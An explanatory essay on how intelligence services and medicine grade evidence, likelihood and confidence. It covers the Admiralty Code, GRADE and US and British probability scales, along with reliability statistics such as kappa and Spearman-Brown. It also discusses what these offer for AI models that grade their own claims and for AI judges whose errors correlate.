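# Evidence grading in intelligence analysis and medicine, and what it offers to AI systems that grade their own claims

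## What does a grade of evidence measure, and how can one tell whether it works?

Evidence grading labels a report, a claim or a set of studies on an ordered scale to show how well supported it is. Intelligence services have done this since the 1940s, most famously with the Admiralty Code, which pairs a letter for the source with a number for the report. Medicine's main scheme, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), was developed by a group that formed in 2000 and sorts evidence about treatments into four levels, from high to very low. In both fields, the person who acts on the information usually has no time or means to check it, so they rely on whoever examined it to tell them how solid it was.

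People who ask AI models questions face much the same problem. An answer about back pain may present a finding from several large trials and something close to a guess in the same tone. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, notes that a recommendation from several large randomized trials carries different weight from one that rests on a single small study. Readers can take that difference into account only if the answer shows it.

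Hedging words could in principle serve as grades, but models use them poorly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models favoured decisiveness over admitting doubt and reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used a more lenient test, which allowed a model's "perhaps" to differ from a human's as long as it always went with the same level of confidence. To estimate confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted it. Across 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, confidence in single sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1, but the averages for different hedging phrases were close together. Most models kept roughly the same ranking of phrases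 from task to task, but for several of them much of that ranking came from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

One remedy is a grade from a short, fixed scale with published definitions. The same label can refer to quite different things, so it helps to know what it describes before asking whether the scale works.

### Five things a label can report

Suppose a traveller wants to know whether the airport bus takes less than 45 minutes. Her neighbour Maria tells her that it took 35 minutes yesterday. If someone now writes "good" next to this, the word could refer to any of the following:

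- Source reliability, which is about Maria. She rides the bus most days, she can read a clock, and she has been right about buses before.
- Information credibility, which is about the one report that yesterday's trip took 35 minutes. Does another passenger remember the same thing, and does it fit the timetable?
- Certainty of evidence, which is about everything that bears on the question, taken together: Maria's report, the timetable, six months of arrival times from a transit app. How sure can the traveller be that the typical trip takes less than 45 minutes?
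- Likelihood, which is the probability of a claim or an event, such as an 85% chance that tomorrow's bus makes it in time.
- Strength of a recommendation, which is about what to do: "you could take the bus", or "definitely get a taxi".

These can vary independently. Maria may be an excellent source who stayed at home yesterday and is repeating what a colleague said. Six months of data may show almost beyond doubt that the bus runs late one day in three, in which case the evidence is very good but the likelihood of arriving on time is only 67%. Someone with nothing but a hunch could also say 67%. Intelligence analysts use the term "analytic confidence" for how sound the basis for a judgment is. With the same evidence and the same 67%, the bus is fine for a trip to the airport café but a bad idea for the last flight before a wedding, because being late would matter more.

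Medicine builds some of these separations into its rules. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as how sure one can be that a true effect lies in a particular range or on one side of a particular threshold, as in the traveller's question about 45 minutes. Each important outcome gets its own rating, so a blood thinner could have high-certainty evidence on strokes and low-certainty evidence on serious bleeding. A guideline panel makes a further judgment when it issues a strong or conditional recommendation for or against the drug, because it also weighs the size of the benefits and harms and how much people value each outcome.

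None of the five is the same as truth. Tayebi Arasteh's collection of clinical claims includes 395 once-standard medical practices that a randomized trial later overturned, and nearly all of them are labeled "high" for how strong their support appeared before the trial. Even a grading scheme that works will have some reversals. If "high" meant right 95 times in 100, five failures in 100 would be expected. One has to measure the failure rate to tell whether a scheme is working this way or is simply wrong.

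### Measuring agreement

Researchers test grading schemes for reliability, validity and calibration. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different people give the same item the same grade. Test-retest reliability is the extent to which one rater gives the same item the same grade on a second occasion (many texts call this "intra-rater reliability" when the instrument is a person). Validity is whether the grades track what they are meant to track. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out to be true. Reliability is easier to test because it requires only raters and items to grade, whereas validity and calibration require outside facts to compare the grades with.

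Even the easy test of whether raters agree with themselves can give poor results. McHugh's 2012 primer on rater agreement cites a study of people measuring bones on X-ray images in which the coefficients for self-agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.90.

The obvious measure of agreement is a percentage, and its weakness is that raters agree fairly often by luck. Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, subtracts the luck:

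kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each sort 100 claims into "well supported" and "poorly supported", and each rates 90 as well supported. If they sorted at random at those rates, they would both choose "well supported" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the claims and "poorly supported" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18 ≈ 0.22.

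The figure of 0.22 is a better guide than the 86% agreement to how consistently the raters identified poorly supported claims. With these totals, they must have agreed on 83 well-supported claims and only 3 poorly supported ones. Each rater flagged ten claims as poorly supported, and the other rater disagreed about seven of those ten.

Real data can look like this. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which two examiners checked the eyes of 60 dogs for an abnormality that counts against breeding. On the left eyes they agreed 88% of the time, chance alone would have given 86%, and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, but kept the agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77.

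McHugh thinks this may be a fault in kappa. The formula's estimate of chance agreement holds only if raters guess on every item, independently, at rates that match their totals, and trained people don't do that. McHugh advises calculating both the percentage and kappa. That seems right, but when the rare category is the one that matters, the low kappa is informative. Between them, the two examiners marked eight left eyes "no", and they agreed on one. The same pattern would be a problem in a grading scheme meant to pick out the few badly supported claims in a long answer.

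The verbal scales for interpreting kappa deserve less trust. On a common one, proposed by the statisticians Landis and Koch in 1977, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, but McHugh considers anything below 0.60 inadequate.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements as equal. So for ordered scales, the UCSF textbook chapter *Reliability and measurement error* uses weighted kappa, which counts "high" versus "moderate" as a smaller disagreement than "high" versus "very low". For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters or noise.

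### Why several raters do better than one

Treating reliability as a share of variance also explains why averaging raters' scores helps. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) defines reliability as true variance divided by true variance plus error variance. Suppose that 40% of the variance in one rater's scores reflects real differences between items and 60% is error, so that reliability is 0.40. If we average the scores of three such raters whose errors are independent, the true variance stays at 0.40, but the errors partly cancel and their variance falls to a third, from 0.60 to 0.20. Reliability rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 0.67.

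The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, where r is the reliability of one rater and k the number of raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For k = 3 and r = 0.40 this is 1.2 / 1.8, again 0.67. Five raters would reach 0.77 and ten would reach 0.87, so the gains shrink quickly. *PainterBench* (2026) applies the formula to a large set of human ratings of how creative drawings are. One rater's reliability is 0.39, and the reliability of the average of eight ratings is 0.84.

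Three raters are not always enough to produce a reliable score. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (2026), people scored AI answers about recovery from back surgery. For overall quality, the intraclass correlation was 0.52 for a single rater and 0.77 for the average of three. For accuracy, arguably the score patients should care about most, it was 0.25 and 0.50. By Koo and Li's rule of thumb, values below 0.5 are poor and values from 0.75 to 0.9 are good. They also advise researchers to report the figure that matches actual use, which is the single-rater figure if one person will do the grading in practice.

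The formula holds only if each added rater is as reliable as the existing ones and correlates with them to the same degree. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) states this condition when it applies the formula to a panel of five AI judges, and it treats the result as an upper bound because the judges come from different model families.

### When raters agree and are all wrong

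A more serious problem with the formula, and with every measure of agreement so far, is that raters can share the same error. If Maria and another neighbour both got their travel times from the same outdated timetable, they are not independent sources, and they will agree perfectly and both be wrong. Kappa cannot detect this, and Spearman-Brown makes it worse because it counts any error that the raters share as real variation between items. If every rater grades one level too generously, the average of a hundred raters will also be one level too generous, even though its reliability is very high.

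Two raters who agree on 82% of items could be right about far fewer, but agreement is easily mistaken for accuracy. In a primer, McHugh interprets percent agreement as the percentage of the data that are correct, despite also quoting Cohen's warning that, in the typical situation, "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments".

For AI judges there are now figures on how much this matters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, built from five small open models with two styles of prompt each, choose the better of two answers where the right choice was already known. They could therefore correlate the judges' errors, which a study of agreement alone cannot do. The average correlation was 0.21. To translate this into a number of independent judges they divide n by 1 + (n − 1) × the correlation, and the ten judges come out at about 3.5.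 (This measures lost information. It doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.)

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Three such judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues, however, found hardly any difference between judges from one company and judges from several, so adding a judge from another company may help less than one would hope. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from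 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three top models alone, 91.5% against 93.3%.

### Validity and calibration

Checking whether grades are right requires comparing them with the right answers. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that a reliability figure can reveal little without them. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten points each. Zhu then calculated a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which measures how closely the ten marks agree with one another, and got 0.52, the same as for the error-free answer key. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at about 5%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Koo and Li similarly warn that the intraclass correlation can be low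 simply because the items are too much alike.

Comparing the verdicts with the answer key was more useful because it showed that the model marked leniently, which measuring its consistency could not have shown. The model gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and refused credit for only 0.1% of those that were there.

Evidence grades can rarely be checked against known correct grades. The closest substitute is to check later whether reports from the best-rated sources proved true more often than reports from the worst-rated ones, and whether highly graded medical findings held up better than lower-graded ones in larger studies. If the top and bottom grades do equally well, the scheme has no validity, even if its raters agree closely.

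Calibration is a stricter requirement and applies only where the label is a probability or someone has attached one to it, so "moderate" on its own can't be well or badly calibrated. The label "70% likely" is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims that carry it turn out to be true. A reader who knows how often claims with each label turn out to be true can sometimes correct for poor calibration. For example, if 70% of claims labelled 90% are true and half of those labelled 70% are true, the reader can take "90%" to mean 70% and "70%" to mean 50%.

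Good calibration can also be useless. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to believe. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues report that published methods for factual questions mostly reach 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a score of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the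 model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. At 0.85 it would still lose about 28% of them, and the loss falls below 5% only when discrimination reaches about 0.95.

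## How does the Admiralty Code grade a report, and do analysts use it consistently?

The Admiralty Code grades a report with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. A report marked B2 comes from a "usually reliable" source and is "probably true". The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed the code during the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, a wartime officer in the division, credited the idea to its director, John Godfrey, according to Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability*. The US Army and NATO adopted the code, and NATO's 2016 intelligence doctrine still contains it.

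Usually one person reads the raw report and picks the letter and number, and an analyst elsewhere, who may never learn who the source was, decides how much weight to give the report. This works only if graders apply the levels consistently and analysts read them as the graders meant them.

### The twelve levels

The short labels are almost the same across manuals, but the fuller definitions differ. In the table, the definitions of the letters follow a US Army manual reproduced in the same Wikipedia article. The definitions of the numbers follow NATO's 2003 standard, which specifies what counts as confirmation.

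| Code | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about the source's authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a record of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; a record of mostly valid information |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubts; some valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubts; some valid information in the past |
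| E | Unreliable | No authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a record of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Too little information about the source |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources (now "completely credible") | Agrees with existing information and certainly comes from a different source |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence is uncertain, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
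| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation for a higher grade, but no conflict with earlier reports |
| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with earlier reports |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with an established pattern |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing to compare it with |

F and 6 mean that nobody can judge yet, so they are not the bottom of the scale. An E source has a bad record, whereas an F source may be excellent but new. An anonymous letter is graded F, but if a patrol plane photographs exactly what the letter describes, the report becomes F1 and deserves attention.

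People easily lose this distinction, perhaps because F comes after E. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked US Army captains to estimate which number a report carried when they knew only its letter. Most captains thought the letter was a clue to the number. For a source rated F, they put the chance of a 1 at 9% on average and the chance of a 5 at 21%. They expected confirmed information from an unknown source about as rarely as from one with a bad record.

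In an invented example, a coastguard station hears from the night watchman at a small harbour that a trawler, the *Petrel*, will land smuggled cigarettes on Thursday. Of the watchman's eleven earlier reports, nine were right, one was wrong and one remains unsettled. Because his information has mostly been valid, the duty officer writes B. For the number, the officer tries to judge the report without considering who sent it. Earlier reports have the *Petrel* landing cigarettes on other Thursdays, which makes another run likely, but nobody else has mentioned this one, so the officer writes 2 and the report goes out as B2.

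Now suppose a fisherman tells the station the same thing. If he watched the crew load the cigarettes, the number becomes 1. If he heard the story from the watchman in the pub, it stays at 2, because the station still has only one source. A source with a good letter can also give a report that gets a poor number. If the watchman had said that the *Petrel* would be empty on Thursday, contradicting everything in the file, he would still be a B source, but his report would be a 4 or a 5.

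### What the definitions leave open

The watchman's record of nine out of eleven sounds like a B, "usually reliable", but seven out of eleven might too, because the definitions give no cut-off. C and D are even harder to separate. Both describe a source whose reliability is in doubt but who has provided some valid information in the past, and they differ only in whether the doubts are "significant".

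In their 2019 critique of the scales, Daniel Irwin and David Mandel mainly object to this vagueness. They also object that NATO's standard for source reliability doesn't account for whether a source saw something or heard about it, or whether the source is competent to judge it. A source's reliability can vary by subject. The watchman, for example, knows which boats come in but may not know what is in a sealed crate.

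Hearsay can make a report much less reliable. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker (*From Unreliable Sources*) treats reliability as the share of the original information that survives each retelling, and multiplies the shares. If one source preserves 50% of the information and the next preserves 90% of what it receives, 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or 45%, of the original survives. An analyst who sees a good letter for the last source could easily overestimate how much of the original information the report preserves.

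The number scale has a different problem because it combines two questions. Levels 1 and 2 depend on whether another source independently reports the same thing, while levels 3 to 5 depend on how well the report fits what the service already believes. Samet wondered how a grader should rate a highly improbable report when a few sources confirm one another. Such a report could be a 1 or a 5 under the definitions.

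Grading reports by how well they fit what is already known also penalises surprising news, which is sometimes the most valuable kind. A warning that a quiet neighbour is about to attack gets a poor grade because it conflicts with the established pattern, though that conflict is what makes it important. Tucker cites Israel's failure to act on human sources who warned of Egypt's plan to attack in 1973, and blames analysts who relied on what they already believed. The code didn't cause that failure, but a grade of 4 or 5 would have given the analysts another reason to ignore the warning.

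An enemy can exploit a letter grade that is based on a source's past performance. Tucker describes an adversary who feeds a service many true but trivial reports through one source, giving it an excellent record, and then uses it to pass on a single harmful lie. Judging the source only on reports of similar importance would help in principle, but there may be only two or three of them, or none.

Tucker's more basic objection is that the code leaves the reader with two judgments and no rule for combining them. Is B3 better than C2? Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for combining an earlier probability with new evidence:

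probability after the report = (probability before × chance of this report if the claim is true) / chance of this report whether or not the claim is true

Suppose that, before any report, there is a 20% chance that the *Petrel* will land cigarettes on a given Thursday. If it is going to, the watchman reports it 80% of the time, and if it isn't, he wrongly reports a landing 5% of the time. The chance of getting his report is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20, and the probability that it is true is 0.16 / 0.20, or 80%. If the earlier probability had been 1%, the same report would be only about 14% likely to be true. So an analyst can't turn "usually reliable" into a probability without some idea of how likely the claim was beforehand.

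Tucker matches the letter to the watchman's hit and error rates, and the number to the probability before the watchman spoke. The match is loose because a 1 also reflects confirmation, which should raise the probability afterwards. Analysts who disagree about "usually" may disagree just as much about 80%, but with a percentage they would at least see that they disagree.

British police forces have moved to a simpler scale that deals with some of these complaints. Their old form had five levels for the source and five for the information. The current form, published by the College of Policing, has only three for the source: reliable, untested and not reliable. Officers no longer have to choose between "usually" and "fairly", and "untested" is in the middle, so people are unlikely to mistake it for the worst grade. The information scale still has five levels, but four of them record how the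 source came to know the information: directly, indirectly with corroboration, indirectly without it, or in some unknown way. The fifth is for information that the officer suspects is false. Two officers are more likely to agree on whether a source saw something or only heard about it, which is a question of fact, than on whether it is "possibly" or "probably" true.

### How graders assign the codes

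The best-known figures on how people assign codes come from a US Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace described in 1968. According to Samet, fewer than half of the reports in the exercise had any rating. Of those that did, 87% had a letter and number in the same position on their scales (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were rated B2.

Graders could have produced the 87% match while using the code properly. Good sources tend to send true reports, and when a grader knows only who sent a report, the source's record is the best available guide to whether it is true. Some of the matches also occur by chance because B and 2 are such common grades, which kappa corrects for. If graders had given 80% of reports a B and independently given 80% a 2, then 64% would have been graded B2 by chance.

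The 74% is harder to excuse. An analyst who sorted the graded reports by code would have found three-quarters of them in one pile, so the code did little to help anyone choose among them. Irwin and Mandel suspect that B2 is popular because it is an "accountability sweet spot": it signals that the report is worth having and doesn't commit the grader to certainty. That is a plausible guess about motives, and I know of no experiment that tests it. <br>

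## How do finished intelligence assessments state likelihood and confidence?

An intelligence service's customers usually want the answer to a question, such as whether one country will attack another this year. That answer may rest on dozens of reports and a good deal of reasoning, so the letter and number given to each report don't provide a grade for the conclusion. Analysts therefore state how likely the event is, usually in words that stand for published ranges of probability, and sometimes add how much confidence they have in the basis for that judgment.

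### Kent's table of odds

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had approved the wording. His *Words of Estimative Probability* describes how the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent's answer of 65% shocked the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

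Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to give such words fixed meanings. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. The version that Kent published in 1964 has five levels between certainty and impossibility:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
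- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

"Possible" isn't on the list. Kent wanted to reserve the word for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban "serious possibility" and similar phrases. For the same reason, Kent disliked the Admiralty Code's rating of 3, "possibly true", which puts the word in the middle of a scale of odds.

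Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. Their more practical objection, which Kent conceded, was that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, and the CIA's introduction to a later edition of Kent's essay notes that the effort to quantify judgments "did not prevail".

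### The reforms after the Iraq estimate

US intelligence agencies adopted common standards for stating likelihood and confidence only after a major error about Iraq's weapons. In an October 2002 estimate, they stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, relying partly on false claims from an informant codenamed Curveball. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The estimate also did not explain its confidence levels, according to the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff.

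In 2004 Congress passed a law that required reviews of how well analysts expressed uncertainty. The new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued Directive 203 in 2007. The 2015 revision, *Analytic Standards*, gives analysts two sets of seven probability terms, with instructions to choose one set. ODNI reapproved the standards in 2023.

Britain has a similar scale, the probability yardstick. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, first developed it in the early 2000s. The British figures below come from *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts.

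| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
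| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

Adjacent American bands share endpoints, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, and none includes exactly 50%. Kent wanted to ban phrases like "realistic possibility", but now that it has a published range, it can at least no longer mean 80% to one board member and 20% to another.

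NATO's 2016 doctrine has only five bands, and it uses some of the same terms as the British scale for different probabilities. "Highly likely" means more than 90% in a NATO assessment and about 80% to 90% in a British one. "Unlikely" covers 10% to 40% in a NATO assessment, a wider range than in a British one. Someone who reads assessments from several allies has to remember which scale each one uses.

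The bands also discard information. US analysts would call both a 56% chance and a 79% chance "likely", though a government might act on one and not the other. PHIA uses words because most judgments don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. An analyst could avoid that problem by writing "55% to 70%", which conveys the uncertainty and is still narrower than the band.

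Directive 203 is much vaguer about confidence. It mentions "high confidence" as an example but doesn't define the levels. Most agencies use three levels from the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates. Roughly, high confidence means good information or a question that permits a solid judgment, moderate confidence means credible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence means fragmentary information or questionable sources. The National Intelligence University found that agencies all put the quality of sources first, but disagreed about whether to count the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.

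The directive does forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst can write "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgment because..." but not "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely." Senior readers had complained that the combined sentences confused them.

All this belongs to one of nine "tradecraft standards", which ask analysts to:

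1. describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods
2. express and explain the uncertainty in major judgments
3. separate information from assumptions and judgments
4. analyse alternatives
5. show why the analysis matters to the customer
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain whether and why judgments have changed
8. make accurate judgments
9. use charts, maps and other visuals where appropriate

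ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, known as Directive 206, gives the details of the first of these. Analysts must add an endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one, and the note should point to the most original suitable source. That makes it harder for three reports of the same rumour to pass as three sources. Analysts must also briefly describe whatever affects the source's quality, such as its access, possible bias, age or the risk of deception. The reader therefore gets a written explanation of why the source deserves trust, instead of an Admiralty Code rating such as B2.

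A third element is the source summary statement, in which the analyst describes the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a group, which sources matter most, and which corroborate or contradict one another. This is the closest thing in the two directives to an assessment of a body of evidence, but ODNI only "strongly encourages" it. Federal News Network reported that a further standard, from December 2024, covers the citation of public and commercial data, including AI-powered services.

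### Can a judgment be almost certain and low-confidence?

Stating confidence separately from likelihood is useful because two estimates can give the same probability with very different amounts of evidence behind them. For example, someone has tossed one coin 10,000 times and got 5,000 heads, while nobody has ever examined a second coin, which may be weighted either way. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both.

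Now suppose that each coin is tossed ten more times and lands heads nine times. If every possible weighting of the second coin seemed equally plausible at the start, Laplace's rule gives the new estimate:

chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

This is 10 / 12, or 83%, for the unexamined coin and 5,010 / 10,012, or 50.04%, for the well-tested coin. The same evidence moved the first estimate by 33 percentage points and the second by 0.04.

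A person who has to bet on one toss now should treat the coins alike. The difference matters to someone who can wait, because ten trial tosses are useful with the second coin and nearly worthless with the first. A government that receives a low-confidence judgment may likewise want to collect more information before committing, or choose a reversible plan.

PHIA defines confidence as the "soundness and stability" of the foundations for a likelihood. British analysts rate the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would raise their confidence. That last part is probably more useful to a reader than the rating.

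The objection is that some combinations of likelihood and confidence make no sense. The National Intelligence University's example is "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow", followed by a statement of low confidence. If the evidence is that poor, the analyst should not have written "almost certainly".

A little arithmetic shows how far the objection goes. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities that the analyst might hold after seeing new information, each weighted by its chance of coming about. (If the average were lower, the analyst should already have lowered the estimate.) Suppose an analyst says 99% but thinks that next week's report might cut this to 60%. Even if every other possible report would raise the estimate to 100%, the chance q of the bad report has to satisfy

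0.60 × q + 1.00 × (1 − q) = 0.99

which makes q 2.5%. An analyst who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of that bad report can't consistently say more than 90%. At 50% there is far more freedom: new information might be equally likely to send the estimate to 0% or to 100%, or it might be almost certain to leave it where it is.

So the objection holds near the ends of the scale but not in the middle. New information can't be likely to move a 99% judgment very far, but it may or may not be likely to move a 50% judgment far, so in the middle the confidence level adds information that the likelihood can't provide.

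American usage is less consistent than this. In *Looking at the Fine Print*, the intelligence scholar Kristan Wheaton argued that confidence of this kind makes sense only alongside a stated likelihood, and complained that US estimates explain the term one way and use it another. The National Intelligence University points out that the same factors affect both measures. An analyst may say "likely" instead of "very likely" because a source is weak, and then lower the confidence level for the same reason. A reader who then discounts the judgment for its low confidence counts the weak source twice.

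Analysts also seem to default to "moderate", much as graders of single reports settled on B2. The university said the agencies could write clearer guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried one alternative, using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the source material, but dropped it.

The university concluded that years of revised guidance had not shown that confidence levels accurately convey uncertainty. If confidence is about how far an estimate could move, the agencies could test the levels by taking judgments with the same stated likelihood and checking whether the low-confidence ones changed more in later assessments than the high-confidence ones.

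### Can graders score the standards consistently?

ODNI also grades finished products against the tradecraft standards. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes the procedure. Each year the office draws a random sample, and two graders separately score each product from 0 to 3 on every standard except accuracy. They discuss their scores until they agree, and a third grader reviews the result.

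*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) reports two experiments with a slightly simplified version of the official rating scale. In the first, 41 postgraduate students scored 27 reports on invented intelligence problems without training, with three students scoring each report. Agreement between the students was poor (an intraclass correlation of 0.29), and their scores correlated at 0.29 with experts' ratings. In the second, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on scores for a practice report. Both figures rose to 0.61.

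That looks like a large improvement for 45 minutes of training, but the evidence is thin. The second reliability figure comes from ten reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.89. Marcoci and colleagues had chosen the reports that caused the most disagreement the first time, so some improvement was likely by chance alone. Students who had trained together also scored the same report, so they may have learned each other's reading of the scale rather than one shared across groups. The "experts" were members of the research project, and the reports came from the same group of people.

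A larger test by the same project avoids most of these problems. Fifteen people with experience of marking essays trained together for two hours, and each then scored all 64 reports over four days. Reliability was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for the average of three raters, and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the single-rater figure gives nearly the same results, 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen. The researchers called the reliability of three raters borderline good, but it is only moderate on Koo and Li's stricter scale.

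The standard for visuals accounted for much of the inconsistency in the ratings. Leaving it out raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, about as much as doubling the number of raters would have. An agency that wants more consistent ratings might do better to drop or rewrite its least reliable standard than to hire more raters.

These figures are for averages of independent scores, whereas ODNI's graders talk until they agree. Discussion could correct mistakes or let a forceful grader sway the others. Tim van Gelder, a member of the research project, says outsiders don't know how reliable the method is on real intelligence products.

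Van Gelder has other objections to the official scale. Tired graders may credit a report for having a section headed "Assumptions" without checking whether it found the right ones. Some standards combine separate things, so a report that describes its sources meticulously but not its methods gets one score for both. Others overlap, because weighing alternatives is often part of arguing logically. The guidance is also 26 pages long, which is too short for a novice and longer than an expert needs. He suggests that graders might finish much faster if they looked for faults instead of confirming every virtue.

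Adding up the scores would also let a report with terrible logic earn a high total by doing well on everything else. Multiplying the scores would prevent this, but a report with no charts would get zero. Van Gelder finds minimum requirements more convincing. For example, no report could be excellent overall unless its reasoning was excellent. Someone would still have to choose the minimums, but they seem clearly better than a total for a reader who will act on the conclusion, since good maps can't make up for a bad inference.

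### How often are the forecasts right?

A high tradecraft score would matter most if well-reasoned assessments were also more often correct. Marcoci and colleagues say the directive assumes this, but they don't test it. Riehle, a former US intelligence officer, treats good tradecraft, accuracy and influence on decisions as three separate tests of a product. An American estimate from October 1990 correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break up amid ethnic violence, and Riehle thinks it would have scored well on most of the later standards, but it had little effect on policy. Influence is therefore not a reliable measure of accuracy, and someone has to check the forecasts against what happened.

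Intelligence services have checked the accuracy of their own assessments since the 1950s. In 1951, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of Communist intentions. It classed 25 as proved correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". Counting only the settled ones gives 25 out of 28, or 89%. But the committee admitted that it had worded some judgments equivocally enough to leave itself a wide margin of error. It had also entirely missed the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on the South, and the tally left out these failures because it covered only forecasts the committee had made.

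The CIA's "validity studies" ran into similar trouble. They sorted past judgments into "on target", "off the mark" and "cannot tell" to calculate a success rate, but never produced a clear one. Sometimes nobody could find out what a foreign government had decided. A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Riehle recounts how the commander of Estonia's forces told his intelligence chief, "Failure is written into your job description". If the chief warns of a war and the army mobilises, the enemy may call off the attack, and the warning will look like a false alarm.

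A single outcome can't prove a judgment of "likely" wrong, so checking analysts' calibration takes many judgments with the same label. If American analysts are well calibrated, between 55% and 80% of the events they call "likely" should happen.

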